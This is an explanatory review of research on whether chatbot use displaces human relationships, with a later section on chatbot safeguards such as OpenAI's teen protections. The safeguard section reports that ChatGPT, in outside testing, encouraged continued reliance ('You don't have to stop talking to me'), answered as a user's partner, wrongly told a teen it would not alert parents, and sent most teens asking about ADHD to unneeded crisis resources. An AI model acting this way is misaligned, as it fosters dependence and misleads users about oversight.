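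Researchers could test whether loneliness or the product drives heavy use by randomly assigning lonely and well-connected people a warm or a plain chatbot and letting them use it as much as they liked. If warmth added hours mainly among the lonely, reducing loneliness would also reduce the product's appeal. If it added as many hours among the well-connected, social interventions would leave much of the demand in place. Developers already have the users and usage records to run such a trial, but they would need to ask people how lonely they are.

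Relationship-seeking behaviour by chatbots increases users' attachment without making the chatbot more helpful or leaving users better off after a month. That is enough reason to change it, whether or not chatbots cause loneliness. Loneliness is also worth treating because it is painful, even when it does not lead people to use chatbots. Neither measure has been shown to greatly reduce heavy use by itself.

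## Whether time with chatbots replaces time with people

Heavy chatbot use is much less worrying if it doesn't affect a person's relationships. But if a woman used to phone her sister for an hour a night and now spends that hour with a companion chatbot, both sisters may have lost something they need.

### Three hypotheses

The same worry arose about the internet and social media, and researchers have applied three hypotheses from studies of those technologies to chatbots. The displacement hypothesis is that people take some of the time and attention they give a technology from their relationships, which then weaken. The compensation hypothesis is that people with little human contact can get some of what they lack from the technology. The enhancement hypothesis is that the technology mainly helps people who already have good relationships, a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

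| Hypothesis | Contact with people as chatbot use rises | Who benefits from the chatbot | What happens if the chatbot disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Few people in the long run | Contact rises and loneliness falls |
| Compensation | Changes little, as there was little to lose | Mainly people with few ties | Isolated people become lonelier |
| Enhancement | Holds steady or rises among people with strong ties | Mainly people with strong ties | Well-connected people lose a benefit |

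Displacement can occur alongside compensation or enhancement, because displacement concerns what happens to human contact, while the other two concern who feels better. So the relief that De Freitas and his colleagues measured after a single session is not evidence against displacement.

A chatbot can also replace contact with people without taking up much time. Someone who gets a recipe from an assistant in ten seconds may not call their mother to ask for one. But an assistant that helps someone finish a report an hour early could leave them more time for friends. Surveys cannot easily separate these effects, because people who choose to use chatbots heavily may already differ from others in how much time they spend with people.

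### Taking the assistant away

The best test of displacement so far took AI assistants away from people who already used them every day. Dora Zhao of Stanford University, the lead author, ran it with Kraut and Yang between May and July 2026. The participants were 625 Americans who had had a ChatGPT account for at least a month and used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and a comparison group of 319 to give them up for one day. They chose one day instead of none to make the study's purpose harder to guess. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. If someone used a different assistant on a phone, the researchers would not have known unless that person admitted it. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day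 group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the longer break had no effect. Researchers usually treat a difference with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
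| Support from other people | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.05 |
| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socialising per day, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | 0.02 |

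These differences are small. If the standard deviation on the 20-item UCLA scale were ten points, the fall in loneliness would be one point. The break had no detectable effect on mood or general wellbeing. The evidence that people had more interactions is stronger than the evidence that they spent more time socialising. The difference in time, averaged over the fortnight, could easily be due to chance, although it grew as the days went on.

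Companion use cannot be the whole explanation, because about 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Kraut and Yang suggest that assistants replace small exchanges in which people ask each other for help. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the 14-day group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI, and 9.2% of answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

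The pattern of who benefited from stopping fits the explanation that AI had replaced asking people for help better than the explanation that it had taken up time. If AI had simply been taking up time, the people who used it longest each day should have benefited most from stopping, but daily use made no difference to the benefit. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts. They may have gradually lost the habit of asking colleagues for help, though people who signed up early may also differ from those who signed up later in other ways.

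The working day also did not get longer during the break, though it should have if AI had been freeing up time for friends. However, people with fixed office hours would go home at the same time with or without ChatGPT.

If this explanation is right, the usual product safeguards can only do so much. Even if a developer stopped an assistant from claiming feelings or encouraging users to bond with it, an office worker would still have no reason to walk over to a colleague's desk.

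### How far to trust the experiment

Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which 2,895 of the 7,900 ChatGPT users screened were willing to do. The study therefore left out people who would have wanted much more money, and they probably depend on AI more than the participants did. Losing it might push them towards other people or just make them miserable. Some participants may already have wanted to cut down, and they would have been quick to notice any benefit.

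Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness and social contact. In the follow-up survey two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, a difference of 0.43 SD. Yet the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no reliable difference in messages or time. A modest fall may have gone undetected. But if the break changed reported AI use more than actual use, it could have had the same effect on what people said about their social lives.

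Unequal dropout is another problem. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80. If the people who left the one-day group had the busiest social lives, those who stayed would be lonelier on average, and the longer break would look more helpful than it was. By the later follow-up, only 233 people remained in the 14-day group and 209 in the one-day group, so the lasting difference in loneliness is less certain than the original one. The researchers adjusted for missing answers, but this works only if the information they had about participants accounts for who dropped out.

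Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD but found one of about 0.10. Barely detectable effects are more likely than others to be exaggerated or to disappear in a repeat study. The main analysis also differed from the preregistered one, although the preregistered method gave estimates of similar size. Reassuringly, loneliness, support and in-person contact all changed in the direction expected from displacement. The experiment is good evidence that everyday AI use displaces a little human contact, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

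### A year on Character.AI

People who use chatbots for company are a more obvious group to study for displacement. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

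Use at the start of the year did not directly predict wellbeing at the end, after adjustment for earlier wellbeing and current use. But people whose use was intensive at the end spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers estimated the path from chatbot use to wellbeing through lost contact by multiplying the two links:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

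People who scored one SD higher on intensity of chatbot use scored 0.17 SD lower on in-person time, and people who scored one SD higher on in-person time scored 0.14 SD higher on wellbeing. On these estimates, someone whose use was one SD above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 SD lower because of lost in-person contact.

In the paper's estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link between intensive chatbot use and lower wellbeing, which does not support the abstract's claim that it "mainly explained" the link. After adjustment for in-person contact, intensive use was still associated with wellbeing about 0.06 SD lower, though this remaining difference could be due to chance.

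A bigger problem is that the researchers measured current chatbot use, in-person time and wellbeing in the same survey at the end of the year. They asked about in-person time only then, with a single question about the past week, so they cannot tell whether heavy users were seeing people less than before or had always seen little of them.

The end of a man's marriage in the tenth month might leave him unhappy, seeing few people and talking to a chatbot every night. His answers would then fit the idea that chatbots replace time with people, even though the breakup caused all three. The researchers cannot use their model to rule out a shared cause like this, or to tell whether low wellbeing came first, because they chose the order of the links before fitting it. To test the order, they would need to measure chatbot use first, contact with people some months later and wellbeing later still,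 with a starting value for each.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address part of this problem with a simulation that estimated each person's use partway through the year by blending the figures from the start and end. Higher use was still linked to lower wellbeing in every blend, which they take as a sign that the finding is robust. But the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start of the year, as one would expect if it partly reflected what was happening in people's lives at the time of the last survey. The simulation also still used in-person time measured at the end of the year.

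Only 37% of the original participants came back, largely because 60% were no longer active on the survey platform. Intensive chatbot users and people with high wellbeing were less likely to return. The sample may therefore include too few contented heavy users, whose experience would be evidence against displacement. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not know how the missing people would have answered.

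### Giving people a companion

Life events such as the end of a marriage are much less likely to bias a randomised trial, because random assignment tends to spread them evenly across the groups. Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared spending at least ten minutes a day on Replika with spending the same time on word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 of 183 people who finished, the groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, in social health, or in how much they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

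After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the group that played games. On day 7, they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the games group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. If using a companion chatbot reduced people's desire for company, the Replika users should have scored lower. However, the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and did not specify a human, so some people may have been thinking of Replika.

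There was also little sign in the trial that using a companion for three weeks creates a habit. Of the people who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% had kept using Replika after the trial, while 62% had kept playing the word games.

Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had affected their relationships, usually for the better. But their scores on the social health scale, which covers topics such as friendships and belonging, showed no corresponding difference. Either the scale failed to detect a real effect, or people are poor judges of how a chatbot has affected their social lives.

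This result does not rule out displacement. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 SD or more, so it would usually miss an effect as small as the one Kraut and Yang found. Word games also took up ten minutes a day, so if both groups had given up ten minutes with their families, the trial would have shown no difference between them. It tested whether talking to a companion is worse for relationships than another solitary pastime, and over three weeks it did not appear to be. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no change in social health, has the same limitation, since people with warm and cold chatbots spent similar amounts of time on them.

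### What people believe chatbots do to their friendships

Some researchers have asked people directly whether chatbots replace human company. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a companion app in the previous three months. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as that they now arranged to meet people less often because they chatted with AI. Heavier users tended to agree more (a correlation of 0.44), and those who agreed more tended to be lonelier (0.36). In Xiao's model, this perceived displacement accounted for about a third of the link between companion use and loneliness.

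Agreeing with the statements means blaming AI for seeing less of friends. People who hardly use AI are unlikely to do that, so some link with heavy use is almost guaranteed. Xiao acknowledges this problem and also asked how often people saw friends or family face to face. Heavier companion users did so less often, but the correlation was only −0.11. Companion use was thus much more closely tied to the belief that AI was displacing friends than to how often people actually met friends or family. Xiao surveyed people only once, so even the weaker link does not show that AI reduced anyone's contact.

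Xiao's more useful finding is that perceived displacement was more than four times as strongly linked to loneliness among people who define themselves through close relationships as among those who do so least. Two people could give up the same weekly dinner for a chatbot, and only one might feel lonelier. Loneliness would be a poor measure of how the other person's relationships had changed.

*Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) is an even clearer example of expectations being presented as outcomes. It describes a study in *Psychology & Marketing* in which Shaphali Gupta and two colleagues asked 167 students to imagine being lonely and talking to a chatbot. Some students read about an empathetic chatbot and others about a more generic one. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less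 connected to other people, and a sense of closeness to the chatbot accounted for both effects. In a second experiment, 350 students imagined either texting the chatbot or seeing it beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the real world. When the chatbot was empathetic, augmented reality strengthened both expectations.

The students only imagined the conversations, so the experiments show that young people believe in a trade-off between comfort from a chatbot and closeness to other people, not that any friendships were harmed. Gupta's team also read public comments by Replika users, some of whom described experiencing the trade-off themselves. In *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026), Petrova quotes one user who was "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". Such comments establish that chatbots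 displace time with friends for some people, but not for how many, since people whose friendships carried on as before had less reason to write about them.

### Whether the isolated or the well-connected benefit more

Evidence is divided on whether chatbot use is linked to lower loneliness mainly among people with little human support (compensation) or among those who already have plenty (enhancement). Chen and colleagues' survey in Guangzhou favours compensation. It found that companion use was associated with lower loneliness, especially among older people with weak ties. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which followed 1,200 Chinese students through one semester, favours enhancement. Feeling supported by chatbots predicted lower loneliness about eight weeks later among students who started with plenty of support from family and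 friends, but not among those with little.

A student with good friends may use a chatbot to work out how to apologise to one of them, which a student without friends has no occasion to do. But the survey measured how supported students felt and did not record how often they saw other people. It also recruited whole classes without recording which class each student was in, so it could not account for classmates influencing one another. Its results are therefore less certain than the sample size suggests.

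SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports another finding from the Character.AI research that counts against the idea that chatbots make up for a lack of human contact. Users who confided most in chatbots had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The finding comes from a single survey, so it does not show whether the confiding or the low wellbeing came first.

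Age could explain some of the disagreement, since students have more chances than most older people to make new friends. A chatbot may ease a student's loneliness for an evening but keep him from going to the common room, where he would have made a friend. A survey of current contacts would miss this displacement because the friendship had not yet begun.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, partly because some follow people who start using a chatbot and others follow people who stop. A new Replika user still has the same friends and habits after a few days, but someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking her colleagues for advice, and they may have stopped asking her. Guingrich and Graziano studied only the first few weeks of use. Kraut and Yang interrupted established habits and found a larger effect among people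 with older accounts. A trial that begins with new users and ends within a month could therefore miss displacement even if it is real.

The amount of time people spend with chatbots matters too, but the evidence on it is poor. Ten minutes a day can't replace much time with people. Character.AI users averaged perhaps half an hour a day at the start of the year-long study, and some spent more than three hours. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less with others, although Guingrich and Graziano stress how small these effects were. Participants largely chose how long to talk, so those whose friends were away may have talked for longer. None of these studies randomly assigned people to three hours a day, which would be hard to justify.

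A study's results also depend on who takes part. People who use ChatGPT for work usually have colleagues to turn to when they lose access to it, but someone who is housebound may have no one. An average fall of 0.10 SD in loneliness after a break from ChatGPT could mean that most people benefited modestly, or that a few benefited more while the break made others lonelier.

Whether a chatbot seems harmless or disappointing can depend on what it is compared with. In the two-week student experiment, also the subject of SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), using the chatbot did students no harm compared with writing a diary, but it seems to have helped them less than texting a fellow student they had never met. Outside an experiment, a lonely student might scroll through a phone instead of writing a diary or texting a stranger.

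General-purpose assistants probably displace a little of established users' everyday contact with other people. For companion apps, the evidence of displacement comes mainly from users' own accounts and from surveys that cannot separate cause from effect. In Folk and Dunn's year of surveys, chatbot use predicted a greater feeling of isolation but no reliable fall in social connection. Trials lasting a few weeks have not found that companion apps damage people's relationships.

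### What would show that a chatbot is a complement

To show that a chatbot complements human contact rather than replacing it, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall in contact would matter, then show that the true fall is smaller. Failing to find a fall is not enough, because a small trial would miss almost any effect. To rule out a fall of 0.10 SD by the usual statistical standards, a trial that measured contact only at the end would need about 1,200 people in each group, making it several times larger than any trial of removing or adding a chatbot described here. It would need fewer people if it also measured contact at the start.

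A trial should recruit people who already use a companion regularly, including some with few friends. Researchers could randomly ask some of them to stop for a few months and compare them with those who continued. If companions displace people, contact with other people should rise in the group that stopped. If companions complement human contact, it should stay the same or fall, for instance because a shy man no longer rehearses difficult calls before making them. Since losing a companion can cause grief, as it did among Replika users in 2023, the trial would need to exclude people at risk and let participants resume whenever they wanted. It would therefore provide little evidence about the most attached users, just as Kraut and Yang's experiment provides little evidence about people who would refuse $40 a week.

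The trial should also count contact without relying on participants' memory or willingness to report it. With permission, phones can record the number and length of people's calls. The amount of contact does not show its quality, since a man could spend every evening with his wife while typing to someone else. Researchers could ask participants separately whether they had confided in anyone and whether anyone had confided in them.

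A five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, weakly suggests that time with chatbots can complement time with people. Participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot about their feelings reported increasingly liking spending time with others. But they may not have actually spent more time with others, and the trial had only 149 participants.

Chatbot users' friends and relatives would also be worth surveying. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from people to a chatbot, those people lose company too. A sister who no longer gets a phone call each evening may be lonelier than the chatbot user, but studies that survey only users would not measure her loneliness.

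## How safeguards inside chatbots work and what they change

A safeguard added to a chatbot first changes what appears on the screen. A lonely user may see a suggestion to call a friend or a notice that it is time for a break, but may not act on it.

A developer can collect and grade transcripts to find out within days whether a safeguard has improved a chatbot's replies. Finding out whether it has improved users' lives takes weeks or months and requires asking them, preferably alongside a comparison group without the safeguard. Most of the results companies publish are about replies.

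### Training the model to reply differently

The most direct safeguard is to retrain the model. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. It then trained the model to favour the good ones. In the company's example for emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The retrained model replies with thanks, an explanation that it is there to add to what people give the user, and a question about what makes talking to it easier.

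OpenAI estimated that the update cut the share of replies that fell short of its guides by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. The company also asked clinicians to compare replies from different models and ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject.

| Subject | Fall in inadequate replies in real use | Fall in inadequate replies, as judged by clinicians | Adequate replies in the automated test, before and after |
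|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, whereas the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5, so the clinicians' smaller figures do not mean that OpenAI exaggerated the others.

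OpenAI's estimates for real use give the percentage drop in replies that fell short, but not the rates before the update. An 80% cut in such replies about emotional reliance could mean a drop from 10 in every 100 to two, or from 50 to 10. The automated test does have starting rates, but OpenAI filled it with conversations that were likely to go wrong, so its scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

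The grading also has limits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which describes a related set of tests, explains that language models did the grading. These models can apply the company's definition of a good reply to thousands of conversations, but they will also repeat any mistake in that definition. Even experts disagree about what counts as a good reply. When clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had each tossed a coin. A score of 97% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides, and clinicians might dispute some of the replies that passed.

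OpenAI has since built some of these limits into the training of its models. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added new safety training for under-18 users when it refined the model, instead of relying mainly on protections around it. It trained Astra not to present itself to these users as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas of the under-18 tests, including emotional reliance. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

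This is an improvement over the previous model, but readers can't add it to the improvement from October 2025. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test conversations.

Early tests of this sort also tended to cover difficult moments, while dependence builds up over many conversations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists benchmarks in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

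Outside evaluators have also found improvement, at least in crises. Transluce, an independent research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of leading models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users who were obviously in crisis. They still sometimes responded poorly when suicide came up in creative writing or role-play. This is a serious weakness in companion use, where much of the conversation may be fiction. Common Sense Media (2025) similarly found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

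### Detecting risk and switching models

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that reads messages and estimates whether they belong to a risky category. By October 2025, OpenAI was moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. The user stays in the same chat, but a different model writes the next reply.

False alarms are as much of a problem for safeguards as for counting users in trouble. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, it would raise more than two false alarms for every message it flagged correctly. The developer could reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for flagging messages, but the classifier would then miss more people in danger.

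How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each alarm triggers. If a classifier wrongly flags a student who is writing a crime story, switching her to a more cautious model does her little harm, but telling her parents that she may be suicidal does much more. A company therefore has good reason to switch models readily and alert parents sparingly, though parents will then hear about fewer real crises.

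Some dangers can't be seen in any single message. OpenAI uses a system it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra did better than earlier models in tests of conversations about self-harm and violence where the user's intent became clear only gradually.

Switching models could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone attached to a particular chatbot's manner may feel that they are suddenly talking to a stranger in the middle of a personal conversation. Users' grief over losing GPT-4o suggests that some would mind a great deal.

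### ChatGPT for Teens and replies in a crisis

In August 2026, OpenAI combined several safeguards in one package of instructions, classifiers and features, which ChatGPT switches on for accounts that OpenAI believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promises break reminders, cues that identify ChatGPT as AI, limits on ChatGPT's claims to have feelings, and additional alerts for parents.

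Common Sense Media tested it for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The prompts included 390 about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific type of health professional or a general medical service. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

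| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's replies on suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with some crisis resource stayed at 88%. On depression, the share that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral asked a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but 13% did afterwards.

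ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or disordered eating, and clinicians judged many of its crisis replies sound and some better than before. But in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), it sent teenagers to crisis resources they did not need. Teenagers who see this advice after every question may stop reading it before they need it.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the testers repeated the same prompts while OpenAI looked at what real teenagers saw, and the teenagers' conversations may have covered different subjects. Even the testers found that hotline referrals rose on drugs and alcohol, from 4% to 58%.

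The test is better evidence of what a teenager could expect in September than of what the teen version changed, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds, as the institute acknowledges, and it released GPT-6 Astra during the second. The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it keeps sole control of its findings.

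OpenAI's under-18 scores have risen while an outside test finds fewer referrals, which may be partly because they measure different things. OpenAI's safety tests mainly check that the model does not write something its policies forbid. A warm, harmless reply to a depressed teenager could pass such a test even if it didn't give her anyone to call.

The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The crisis results alone don't fully support that conclusion, because they don't show how the same teenagers would fare without ChatGPT. They do support the narrower complaint that parents may trust the product more than they should. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version doesn't behave very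 differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of noticing.

### Limits on claimed feelings

A limit on chatbots' claims to have feelings applies to every reply, so the chatbot does not have to detect a crisis first. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, says they should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that they have feelings or consciousness.

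Research by Kirk and colleagues gives the goal good support. Their less relationship-seeking chatbots produced less attachment and were just as helpful. But OpenAI has had trouble getting ChatGPT to follow the rule. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were much the same before and after the launch. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was deep blue. When a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to it too much, its reply treated the concern as serious but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

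ChatGPT was firmer about romance. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and when a tester confessed to a crush, it said it could not return the feeling. But its filter seems to have depended on obvious romantic language, because when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner.

ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described trouble with a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but it rarely did so when the trouble was how much they talked to ChatGPT. OpenAI could presumably fix this by treating attachment to the chatbot like other risky relationships, as the institute recommends.

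A stricter rule could make chatbots less helpful in a crisis. The institute objects even to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me", because they imply that the chatbot has a mind. Yet a frightened 14-year-old may be more willing to accept a hotline number from a chatbot that has just said it was glad she spoke up. Developers could allow such phrases in a crisis and drop them from small talk, where they mainly make the chatbot seem like a friend.

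Users can also restore some of the warmth that OpenAI's rules are meant to limit. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can choose a friendly style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI presents these settings as a way to make the product feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship.

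### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Reminding users that the chatbot is an AI, not a human, is one of the simplest safeguards. The app shows a notice when a conversation starts or at intervals, or the model includes the reminder in its replies. Most versions don't need to detect anything about the user.

A reminder that the chatbot is an AI could help a young child, or someone whose delusions involve the chatbot. It could also break a user's immersion in a long role-play, during which ChatGPT did not always tell Common Sense Media testers that it was an AI unless they asked. But very few users think they are talking to a person, so most adults would learn nothing new from the reminder.

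Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo raise a more serious objection, that reminders may hurt isolated users. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else will listen already knows it isn't human. A reminder in the middle of the conversation draws her attention to the company she lacks without giving her anyone else to talk to. On this view, a measure meant to protect lonely people could make them feel lonelier, or ashamed of the comfort they had found.

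In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent a month with a cold, formal chatbot ended up no lonelier than those with a warm one. This is indirect evidence that making a chatbot seem less like a person does not necessarily hurt the average user. But the objection is about isolated people, and few of the participants had come looking for a friend. A direct test would randomly assign lonely users of companion chatbots to a version with or without reminders that it is an AI, then measure their loneliness and contact with people over several months. It should also vary the wording, because "I'm an AI" might hurt at a bad moment, while "I'm an AI, so is there someone who could come over tonight?" at least directs the user towards a person.

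### Break reminders

Break reminders suggest that the user stop for a while once a conversation has lasted a certain time or reached a certain number of messages. The user can ignore the suggestion, so it works only on people who have lost track of time or already half want to stop.

In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media's testers saw two such reminders. Both appeared in conversations of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half of chatting. One came about 40% of the way through and the other about 60%, so perhaps 35 and 55 minutes in. Testers saw no reminders during three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts, because they had spread the prompts over several chats. The app seems to have measured the length of each chat instead of the teenager's total time, so a lonely teenager who starts a new chat whenever the subject changes could talk all evening without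 seeing a reminder.

OpenAI could improve its break reminders by counting time across chats, but ChatGPT's replies can still undermine them by inviting users to keep talking. When testers asked whether they could talk all night, ChatGPT agreed, while noting the importance of sleep. In crisis conversations, it often ended with an offer to continue.

Quiet Hours, a parental control, are a stronger measure because they shut the app for part of the day. Testers could get around them only by changing the device's time zone. A lock like this should cut late-night use of ChatGPT more reliably than a suggestion does, but neither shows what teenagers do instead. They might sleep, message a friend or open another chatbot.

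### Age prediction

Protections for teenagers apply only to accounts that the company believes belong to teenagers. OpenAI uses the age people give when they sign up, and runs a machine learning model to look for minors who have registered as adults. The model's inputs include how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and any age they mention. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age through an outside identity-checking company.

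Common Sense Media's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, so a parent reading the chat could assume that the teen protections were on.

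OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide whether to switch an account to the teen version. The test lasted only one week, so it does not show that the accounts would never have switched. The company also said that users get some extra protection while they wait, though less than the teen version provides. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because a system that treated every mention of being 13 as true would restrict novelists, teachers and people who were joking. But a child in distress might easily have a seriously harmful conversation during those two weeks. Applying the full protections as soon as someone claims to be a child, and removing them if the claim proves false, could reduce that risk.

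### Parental controls

Parental controls involve someone who knows the child. Once a parent and a teenager have linked their ChatGPT accounts, the parent can change certain settings and schedule Quiet Hours. If OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation, they can alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alerts originally covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in September 2026. OpenAI has also announced a trusted contact feature for adults.

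To see what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents' accounts and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but no alerts arrived.

Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of the tests on those subjects. The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, so if a teenager has used ChatGPT only for homework, a first disclosure might not trigger an alert, however alarming it is.

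OpenAI's alternative explanation is that accounts need about three hours to finish linking and that much of the testing took place before then. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and stood by its interpretation. New accounts have both a short history and a recent link, so the test does not fully separate the two explanations, but the accounts linked for more than three hours are evidence against OpenAI's. Neither explanation would reassure a parent who links accounts because of an immediate concern.

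The institute points out that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. This would be harder to do for a general-purpose assistant with more than a billion weekly users, because even a low rate of false alarms would lead to a great many calls.

Alerts can also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. One of the testers' fictional teenagers had an abusive father and told ChatGPT that she would be in danger if it contacted him. A system that alerted him promptly would score well on speed but might make her situation worse. The controls also miss some families, because linking accounts is voluntary and a teenager can unlink at any time. No one receives alerts about teenagers without a linked parent. The most isolated teenagers may be the least likely to have a parent who sets up the controls.

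Teenagers need to know how parental alerts work. On a linked account with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told one tester that it would not contact parents. A teenager who believed this, confided in ChatGPT and then heard from her mother might not confide in anyone the next time.

### Closing open-ended chat to minors

In late 2025, Character.AI went beyond limiting what its characters could say and closed open-ended chat to users under 18. Because a 15-year-old can no longer have these conversations, the company only has to know her age and doesn't have to recognise a crisis or judge whether she has become too attached.

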